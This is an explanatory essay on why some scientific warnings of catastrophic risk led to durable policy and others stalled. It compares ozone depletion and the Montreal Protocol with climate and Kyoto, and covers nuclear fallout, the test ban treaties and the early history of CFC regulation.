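# Why some catastrophic-risk findings produced durable policy and others stalled

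## The cases, the outcomes and the rival explanations

Several times since the Second World War, scientists have found that an ordinary activity, such as burning coal or using a spray can, endangers whole populations, and have warned governments about it. Some of these findings led to binding rules that have lasted for decades, while others became just as famous but changed much less.

Two American presidents of the same party supply the clearest contrast. On April 5, 1988, Ronald Reagan signed the papers that committed the United States to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required its members to halve their production and consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. The Senate had approved it unanimously three weeks earlier, and in his statement, which the Reagan Library (1988) keeps, Reagan called it "a monumental achievement". In March 2001 George W. Bush wrote to four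 senators about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gases of industrial countries. He opposed it. It exempted 80 percent of the world and would seriously harm the American economy, he wrote in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), and he cited a Senate vote of 95-0 as proof that the country agreed. (That vote came in July 1997, over four months before negotiators finished the protocol, so the senators were ruling out terms in advance.)

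Ozone depletion and climate change looked like similar problems. Both involved long-lived gases that many countries released and no country could deal with alone, and in both cases the United States was among the largest emitters. Yet *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that the Montreal Protocol largely eliminated the chemicals it covered, while the Kyoto Protocol produced only modest steps.

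### Six findings

Ozone and climate are two of the six cases. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later. The finding that carbon dioxide warms the earth is much older, with an early paper in 1896. It led to a framework treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but worldwide emissions have kept rising.

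Two more cases concern nuclear weapons. Test explosions in the 1950s scattered radioactive fallout around the world, and some of it reached milk and children's bones. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Twenty years later, scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could darken the sky and cool the land enough to ruin harvests, an effect they named nuclear winter. The idea became famous within months, but no arms treaty is based on it.

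The remaining two cases are pollution problems that the United States reduced mainly through national law. Oil companies added lead to gasoline from the 1920s to make engines run smoothly, and the exhaust damaged children's brains. American regulators began cutting the lead in the 1970s, and the last country to sell leaded fuel for cars stopped in 2021. In the second case, sulfur and nitrogen gases, largely from power plants and vehicles, turn to acid in the air and fall on lakes and forests as acid rain. Congress capped sulfur emissions from American power plants in 1990.

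### What counts as durable

A policy is durable, in the sense used from here on, if it passes five tests:

- It binds: the law obliges somebody to do something definite.
- Those it binds obey it.
- Governments have kept it or made it stricter.
- It has outlived a change of government.
- The cause of the harm has fallen.

A finding has stalled if it is widely known but has led to no binding measure, or only to measures that governments later reversed or that left the cause in place.

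The Montreal Protocol passes all five. Its members agreed in 1990 to phase out several CFCs, and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by over 95 percent by the time Sunstein wrote. In 1992 Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, sped up the American phaseout. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (Fitzwater, 1992) put American production more than 40 percent below what the treaty allowed. Bush had been Reagan's vice president, so that handover was an easier test than a change of party would have been.

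Other outcomes are mixed. The test ban stopped most fallout but allowed weapons testing to continue, so its score depends on whether fallout or testing counts as the cause of harm. The US Senate unanimously approved the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the United States remained a member under six presidents. But the treaty set no limits on emissions, and a treaty can last a long time because it requires very little of its members. It did require a yearly emissions inventory, which the Trump administration had already skipped when it moved to leave the treaty in January 2026 (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*).

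Compliance is therefore weak evidence by itself that a treaty changed what states did. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a richer district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises that they expect to break. Downs and his coauthors want to judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe depth directly, and any estimate of it is crude, but the fifth test also requires one, because a treaty deserves no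 credit for emissions cuts that would have happened anyway.

### How the United States joins a treaty, and leaves

Whether an American commitment outlives a change of government depends partly on how the country made it. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the Senate's "advice and consent". After negotiators agree on a text, the president sends it to the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present must approve a resolution of ratification before the president can ratify the treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. The Montreal Protocol took this route in under seven months: negotiators concluded it in September 1987, Reagan sent it to the Senate in December, the senators approved it in March and he signed the ratification in April. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but Bill Clinton never sent it to the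 Senate. A president can also join by executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote but does need some other legal authority. Most American international agreements are made this way, according to *The internal legal regime*. Barack Obama and Joe Biden brought the country into the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote by relying on the 1992 climate convention, as AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) recounts. A later president can leave such an agreement without the Senate too, and Donald Trump has left Paris twice. The law is unsettled on whether a president may also withdraw alone from a treaty that the Senate approved.

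### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that policy lasts when there are cheap substitutes. If users can switch to something nearly as good for about the same money, a ban hurts few people and nobody campaigns to undo it. American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the first ozone warnings, and Sunstein notes that they gave up little, since spray cans are not central to anyone's life. If this explanation is right, rules should stall until a substitute arrives and tighten soon after.

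A second explanation is that policy depends on the structure of the industry, meaning how many producers there are and whether they expect to profit from the replacement. This differs from the first explanation because a cheap substitute gives a producer no reason to accept controls if another company will sell it. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, supported international controls in 1986, when work on safe alternatives was going well. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries made the same chemicals and had access to the same science, but the British government was then resisting controls on its behalf. If the industry explanation is right, policy should follow such differences between firms more closely than it follows the evidence of harm.

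The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. That timing is hard to square with the explanation that people act on what they can see. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and the hole made a vivid image, but if this explanation were right, action should have come after the image, and findings that rest on calculations about the future should have stalled.

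Partisan sorting is the process by which positions on an issue come to line up with party membership. If it explains the outcomes, a policy should last while it has supporters in both parties, and once it has them in only one, it should be reversed when the other party takes power. Partisan sorting helps explain whether a policy lasts more than whether a government adopts it.

The last explanation is treaty design, meaning the targets, trade rules, payments, monitoring and exit terms that negotiators control. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, pays poorer members and lets the parties adjust its limits as the science changes. If such terms made the protocol effective, similar terms should also bring results on a harder problem, and better terms might have led to durable policy on some of the findings that stalled.

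### Easy problems and good treaties

The other four explanations mostly concern what political scientists call problem structure, the features of a danger that negotiators have to take as given, such as who causes it, who suffers from it and what stopping it would cost. Comparing treaties to see whether the well-designed ones did better can be a misleading way to separate the effects of structure from those of design. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, explains that structure affects behavior directly and also affects what kind of treaty governments are willing to write. They will accept a ban when alternatives are affordable, and otherwise they tend to settle for slowing the growth of the harm. So an easy problem may produce both a strict treaty and a good outcome.

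Mitchell's example is the number of people involved. A limited number of facilities made ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could trade illegally in endangered species. That difference made the Montreal Protocol easier to enforce than the convention on wildlife trade, and it also shaped the enforcement rules that governments wrote into each treaty. Mitchell argues that a treaty's design should get credit only for the success that the ease of the problem doesn't explain. He still thinks design can matter, because negotiators facing similar problems write different treaties.

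### The prisoner's dilemma, and a way out of it

Game theory shows more precisely what makes a problem easy or hard. Suppose two countries, A and B, share the same air. If either cuts pollution, it loses 3 and each country, itself included, gains 2. The table shows each country's net payoff.

| | B cuts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A pollutes** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

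A does better to pollute whether B cuts (2 against 1) or pollutes (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both pollute and get 0, when both could have had 1 by cutting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for polluting would solve it, because cutting would then be the better choice whatever the neighbor did. But according to a paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, no court can force a state to accept such a penalty, so treaties have to be self-enforcing.

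That is a severe limit. The same paper has a model with ten identical countries, in which each unit of pollution a country removes benefits all ten, and each country's costs rise with the square of its own effort. Acting alone, the countries remove 40 units each. Acting together, they would remove 400 each, and their combined gain would rise from 38,000 to 200,000. But the only stable treaty has three members, because a fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. The combined gain is then only 57,200. The stable number of members varies with the assumptions about costs and benefits, but it remains true that a treaty of this kind can add little when many countries are involved. Large cuts are also harder to enforce than small ones. In a worked example about tariffs by Downs and colleagues, the threat of two rounds of retaliation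 is enough to hold two countries to a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

In the two-country example, if a substitute lowers A's cost of cutting from 3 to 1 while B's stays at 3, A earns 1 instead of −1 by cutting alone. That is more than the 0 it gets if both pollute, and A should cut whatever B does. B still prefers to pollute. But if B also cut, A would gain another 2 and B would lose only 1, so A can afford to pay B to do it.

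This is roughly how American officials saw ozone. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the Montreal Protocol to the United States at $21 billion, against benefits of $1,373 billion if the country acted alone and $3,575 billion if the treaty took effect. These figures are imprecise because they rest on forecasts of skin cancer and cataracts as far ahead as 2165. But even if the estimated benefit of acting alone was sixty times too high, the true benefit would still have covered the cost. Kyoto was the opposite case. If A's cost rises to 5, A loses even when B cuts too, and prominent analyses of the time described the American position this way. Sunstein concludes that neither treaty was a prisoner's dilemma for the United States.

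### What six cases can show

Five explanations, each either present or absent, make 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The explanations also tend to occur together. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists what helped with ozone: a harm that was easy to communicate, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that outweighed the costs for most countries. Because all of these were present, it is impossible to tell from the ozone case which mattered most. Mitchell proposes comparing treaties on nearly identical problems, and suggests the eight agreements on high-seas tuna fishing. The cases here, which include fallout, refrigerants and gasoline, are much less alike.

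These cases are also famous, so the set omits findings that governments dealt with quietly and findings that never reached a newspaper. Including either group could change the pattern.

Some supposed causes of policy may also be its effects. The 1978 aerosol ban gave American chemical companies a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. DuPont was keener to develop replacements if it could expect a world market for them, which an international agreement would help to create. Regulation can therefore encourage the development of substitutes that make a treaty easier to reach, and anyone who waits for a substitute before regulating may wait longer than necessary.

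Even six cases can refute a theory. One clear exception is enough to disprove the claim that a danger must be visible before governments act. The order of events within a case also helps, since a cause must come before its effect. Some of the best comparisons are within a single case. In 1985, Britain and the United States faced the same threat to the ozone layer and had the same science, but they took opposite sides.

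## Nuclear testing: radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban

Fallout became a worldwide issue after an accident in March 1954, and nine years later the three main nuclear powers banned the kind of testing that caused most of it. Ozone took four years longer to get from first paper to treaty. Scientists' warnings may not fully explain the test ban, because the same governments had also just come through the Cuban missile crisis, and the ban still let them test underground.

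### From the bomb to the milk

A nuclear weapon splits uranium or plutonium atoms, and many of the fragments are radioactive, including strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Where the debris lands depends on the size of the bomb and the height of the explosion. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil or coral. Radioactive material condenses on these particles, and the heavier ones fall downwind within about a day. Finer debris from a small bomb stays in the lower atmosphere until rain washes it out, usually within weeks. A bomb of a megaton or more (equivalent to a million tons of TNT) pushes much of its debris into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds. That debris spreads around the world over the months or years it takes to come down, so a test in the Pacific could contaminate pasture in Missouri.

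Strontium behaves chemically like calcium. Cows take it in with the grass and pass some of it into their milk. They pass on calcium more readily, which keeps most of the strontium out, but children drink a lot of milk while their skeletons are growing. Their bodies build the remaining strontium into bone, where it stays for years and irradiates the bone and marrow. Scientists expected it to cause bone cancer and leukemia. (They paid less attention at first to iodine-131, another fragment, which decays in weeks but collects in the thyroid gland.)

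### The fishing boat, the teeth and the argument about small doses

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 6. White ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away and outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 men aboard developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Marshall Islanders living downwind fell ill too. Japanese inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb.

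The Bravo test proved that heavy fallout could injure people far from the explosion. Scientists learned little from it about the much smaller doses everyone else was getting, the doses that a worldwide ban would mostly affect.

The St. Louis baby-tooth survey measured some of those smaller doses. A citizens' committee and local universities began it in December 1958, asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth with details such as the place and date of birth. The crown of a baby tooth forms before birth and in the first year of life and then hardly changes, so it preserves a record of the strontium present at that time. The survey collected roughly 300,000 teeth. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed it, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 levels were higher in children born later. Later analyses put the level in children born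 around 1963 at about fifty times that in children born around 1950.

The survey measured children's exposure to strontium but did not test whether those with more of it got more cancer. Its results also came too late to explain why governments first stopped testing in 1958, though they may have added to the pressure for the 1963 test ban. Children lose their first teeth at about six, so Reiss's paper could cover births only up to the mid-1950s, before some of the largest tests.

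Scientists argued bitterly over how much harm the small doses did. The chemist Linus Pauling assumed that risk is proportional to dose, so that even the smallest dose carries some risk, and he gathered signatures from over 9,000 scientists for a petition to end testing. Scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that both built American nuclear weapons and judged whether testing them was safe, opposed him. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, compared the dose from fallout to the extra cosmic radiation people get from living on higher ground. Edward Teller, at the AEC's weapons laboratory in Livermore, compared the danger to that of being an ounce overweight.

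Pauling and Libby disagreed partly over what to count. Suppose fallout gave each person an extra one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Nobody would notice that risk in their own life, but among the three billion people then alive it would mean 30,000 deaths. Pauling could stress the deaths and Libby the individual's risk while both used the same estimate. They also disagreed about whether very small doses cause any cancer at all. Observation could not settle that, because 30,000 deaths spread across the world over decades would be undetectable among ordinary cancer deaths.

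Governments agreed to the 1963 test ban while the size of the harm from fallout was still in dispute, and it remains uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, puts the deaths from fallout at hundreds of thousands. A worldwide total like that depends heavily on Pauling's assumption, which radiation regulators still use as a cautious rule. Even at its peak in 1963, the average dose from fallout was less than a tenth of what people receive from natural sources.

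### Why the inspectors never arrived

In July and August 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a complete test ban could be policed. They concluded that a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, and about ten ships, could detect explosions as small as about 5 kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union would do the same. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing.

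The technical agreement soon broke down. New data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had assumed. American researchers then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of doubtful events, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. The Americans first asked for around twenty visits a year and had come down to seven by early 1963, when the Soviet Union was offering three. The two sides had also not agreed on how much ground a team could search or who would be on it.

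The moratorium had collapsed by then. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States then resumed testing too, and in 1962 nuclear powers conducted about 180 tests, more than in any other year.

A ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans avoided the dispute over inspections. Explosions there release debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect outside the country responsible, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and the United States and Britain proposed a partial ban without inspectors in August 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected both but changed his mind in July 1963. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, and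 it took effect that October after the US Senate approved it.

### What moving underground changed

The table rounds the usual counts of tests, which differ slightly over what to include.

| | In the air, under water or in space | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| **July 1945 to August 1963** | about 460 | about 120 |
| **Since August 1963** | about 70, all French or Chinese | about 1,400 |

The treaty was durable policy against fallout. The three countries that signed it in Moscow permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere, and strontium in milk fell within a few years. Underground tests sometimes leaked, but they released far less debris than atmospheric tests.

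The treaty did very little to limit weapons. The world averaged about 32 tests a year before it and nearly 50 a year over the three decades after it. Underground testing, which could replace testing in the air, was more expensive and unsuitable for the very largest bombs, but it let the laboratories keep developing new warheads.

Underground testing, as a substitute for atmospheric testing, may also help explain the treaty's timing. The United States carried out its first contained underground test in 1957 and was offering an atmospheric ban by 1959. The Soviet Union did not test underground until October 1961, and had done so only about twice when it signed the treaty in 1963. An atmospheric ban in 1959 would therefore have ended Soviet testing altogether. By 1963 Soviet scientists had at least tried underground testing, and had also finished a long series of very large atmospheric tests.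 This sequence fits the substitute explanation but does not prove what Khrushchev was thinking.

### Was it the fallout or the missiles?

In a rival account, health evidence played a minor part. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and afterwards both leaders wanted an agreement that would show they could deal with each other. Kennedy also worried about new nuclear powers, especially China. In March 1963 he spoke of a future president facing 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons.

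The dates support this account. Khrushchev refused a partial ban in August 1962 and accepted one eleven months later, after relations between the two governments had changed a great deal but knowledge of fallout hardly had. The Soviet decision to resume testing in 1961 is further evidence, since the case against fallout was already well known.

But the Cuban missile crisis can't explain why governments had wanted to end atmospheric testing since the 1950s. The moratorium and Eisenhower's offer both came years before it. The treaty's wording also shows that the negotiators were concerned about fallout. Its preamble gives one aim as "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The treaty also bans any underground explosion that sends radioactive debris outside the testing country's borders, a rule that limits fallout but does little to prevent the development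 of new warheads. When Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans in July 1963, he listed reduced tension first and fallout second, ahead of the spread of weapons.

Proliferation is the weakest of the three explanations because the treaty could do little to prevent it. China did not sign and exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964, while India signed and so held its first test underground in 1974. It seems most likely that fear of fallout created the demand for a ban and determined what it covered, and that the missile crisis made an agreement possible in 1963. Without the crisis, the same treaty might have come later or not at all.

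France also stayed out of the treaty. It moved its tests from the Sahara to Polynesia, where it exploded bombs in the air from 1966. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and after 1974 it tested only underground. China's last atmospheric test was in October 1980. Both countries gave up atmospheric testing without joining the treaty, and both continued testing underground until 1996.

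### The complete ban that is not in force

The Soviet Union's last nuclear test was in 1990, Britain's in 1991 and America's in 1992. Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994, under a rule that every participant had to agree to the text. India refused, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere.

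By then, weapon designers had a new substitute for test explosions. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, recalls critics' complaint during the talks that the treaty would defeat its own purpose by still permitting computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allowing them also made the ban much easier to accept for countries that had already done hundreds of tests. The United States has done more than half of the world's nuclear tests, and *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reported specialists' warnings that new American tests would lead rivals to test too and let them catch up.

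To take effect, the treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. Nine of those ratifications are missing. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Russia said it wanted parity with the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Elsewhere support is close to universal, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications after Tonga joined in July 2026. But each of the 44 governments has a veto, so the 179 can't bring the treaty into force by themselves.

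The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is operating even though the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization in Vienna, told the Kommersant journalist Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the system will have 337 stations and laboratories, more than 90 percent of which are ready. It picks up tremors in the ground, sound waves in air and water, and radioactive particles. It was designed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT, and can now detect 500 tons anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Russia still operates its 32 facilities and sends the data to Vienna. Floyd also said that the system will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Checking for those requires inspectors, and the treaty allows inspections only once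 it is in force.

Verification, the problem that blocked a complete ban in 1963, remains a problem for much smaller tests. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. China denies it, and the monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's subcritical experiments. They could do this without the treaty.

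### The threats to resume testing

In late 2025 Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing them "on an equal basis". It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Defense Department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion, and some listeners thought Trump was talking about missiles. Russia also threatened to test, but AP reported that its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it would do so only if the United States tested first.

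A year later neither had openly done it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year toward explosive tests, although he believed the White House was still exploring them. Kimball campaigns for the treaty and has reason to raise the alarm, so his statement that the administration had taken no active steps deserves some weight. Two weeks later the Russian foreign ministry expressed particular alarm at American statements about starting test preparations, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In November Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Panamericana's Spanish-language report *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

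The legal barrier is uncertain. A country that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying it, and in 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council stated that a nuclear test would do that. But the duty ends when a country makes clear that it does not intend to join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, as Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* notes, and lawyers could argue over whether that statement was enough to end the duty.

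Mutual restraint has done the most to limit nuclear testing so far. Fewer than a dozen tests have taken place since 1996. Six were North Korean, and North Korea's last was in 2017. By the definition used here, the CTBT has not produced durable policy because it is not in force, but governments have complied with it better than with many treaties that are. The restraint depends on each side believing that the others are also refraining from testing, and the Lop Nur accusation weakens that belief.

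At the start of December 2026, the CTBT still needs nine more ratifications to enter into force. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text of their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing about testing or the CTBT. They set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

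## Ozone: from the 1974 finding to the end of CFC production

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 on the basis of a calculation by two chemists. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, whereas anyone with the right instrument could find strontium-90 in milk in the 1950s. The first dramatic measurements of ozone loss came in 1985 from Antarctica, where the calculation had predicted nothing unusual.

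### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometers up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs came into use as refrigerants around 1930 because, unlike the alternatives, they were neither flammable nor toxic. Manufacturers later put them in foam, air conditioners and especially spray cans. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one CFC in the air over the Atlantic and found about as much as industry had ever released, which suggested that almost nothing was removing it.

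Rowland and Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where such gases would go:

1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground, so they last for decades (40 to 150 years, by the 1974 estimate) and winds slowly carry them into the stratosphere.
2. High in the stratosphere they meet ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. It breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
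3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom, and the two oxygens pair up: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react with another ozone molecule. It may destroy tens of thousands before it ends up in a stable compound that drifts down and washes out in rain. This is why a small amount of CFC could do so much damage. Because the gases last so long, they would keep building up for decades even if emissions stopped growing.

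The health risk was already familiar from a dispute over supersonic airliners, whose exhaust might also have harmed the ozone layer. According to one 1971 estimate, a 1 percent ozone loss would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

### The aerosol ban and the slack years

American manufacturers disputed the theory. A senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that it was "purely speculative", and the industry argued that a few more years of research would do no harm. But shoppers were already giving up sprays. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove that damage had occurred. The 1978 ban, which the EPA issued under a separate law on toxic substances, cut American CFC production for aerosols by nearly 95 percent.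 Sunstein notes that the United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use.

Alternatives to CFC sprays were already on sale. Companies filled their cans with hydrocarbons such as isobutane, which are flammable but cost less than CFCs, and some customers switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Makers of refrigerators, insulating foam and electronics had no equally convenient substitute, and the ban did not apply to them. By the mid-1980s, growth in these other uses had offset most of the fall in world production.

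Little happened between 1980 and 1982. Ronald Reagan's appointees were skeptical of new regulation, and in 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982. The scientific estimates of ozone loss were also falling. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982, and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. The estimates changed mostly because chemists kept revising their measurements of reaction rates. An official who read the last two reports could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

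After a change of leadership at the EPA in 1983, the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols too, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, instead proposed its existing policy, a cap on production capacity set well above what its factories were making. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs.

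### The companies

Around twenty companies made nearly all the CFCs in the industrial world, and five of them were American. DuPont made about half of the American output and a quarter of the world's, which gave it more power than any other company to obstruct a ban. But CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue and were not especially profitable, so it could afford a ban.

In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It also spent roughly $15 million looking for substitutes, then dropped most of the work around 1981. The candidates would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal and the threat of regulation was fading.

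In September 1986 an American industry alliance, and then DuPont, supported international limits on CFCs. DuPont still denied any imminent danger and described the limits as a precaution. It had revived its research on substitutes and said they could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

Sunstein considers the reasons for this shift unclear, but thinks they probably included public relations and the prospect of selling new products. American law may have mattered as much. Environmentalists had sued the EPA to make it regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and a settlement required the agency to decide in 1987. DuPont therefore faced possible controls at home that its foreign competitors would escape. A treaty would bind those competitors too, but DuPont warned that production would move to countries outside the treaty unless membership was broad.

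European producers had no such reason to want a treaty. After the American ban, Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFCs. Aerosols still accounted for about half of European CFC use, so a similar ban, which had cost Americans nothing, would have cost European firms a large part of their sales. CFC exports also earned Britain foreign currency, and the industry warned governments that controls could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. Most European voters were not paying attention. Officials in Brussels speculated that the Reagan administration wanted strict controls because American companies had "secretly developed substitutes".

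DuPont's conduct suggests that it did not yet have a CFC substitute ready to sell. As late as March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. A company with a substitute ready would have had good reason to ask for those cuts.

### A hole the models had not predicted

In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over the survey's station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent by 1984. The station had measured the ozone overhead since 1957, using an instrument that compares ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with others that it absorbs weakly. A NASA satellite had also detected the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA's scientists re-examined the data, they found that the loss extended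 across the whole continent.

The 1974 chemistry could not explain the ozone loss over Antarctica at the end of winter. It works best high in the stratosphere and needs single oxygen atoms, but the ozone was disappearing lower down, where those atoms are scarce at that time of year. Some scientists thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Others blamed nitrogen compounds formed during a peak in solar activity.

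In 1986 Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and her colleagues proposed that chlorine was responsible after all, through different reactions. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica, and the air becomes so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is normally held in two stable compounds. These compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone and become ClO. So much ClO builds up that its molecules combine in pairs. Sunlight breaks up the pairs and frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone, without single oxygen atoms.

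Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that year, and her team found far more active chlorine than normal. The best evidence came in August and September 1987, when NASA flew a converted spy plane into the ozone hole. As the plane crossed its edge, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell. One of the clearest results came from the flight on September 16, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. NASA announced its first results two weeks later.

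### Hats and sunglasses

By then the American government had settled an internal dispute over CFCs. The State Department and the EPA wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent. The White House budget office was skeptical, and some officials agreed with industry that a freeze was enough. On May 29, 1987, the *Washington Post* reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested relying on hats, sunglasses and sunscreen instead of a treaty. Hodel said that the report misrepresented him and that he only wanted the president to see a range of options. Environmentalists pointed out that these measures would not protect crops or fish. The Senate voted 80–2 that year to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the eventual elimination of the chemicals.

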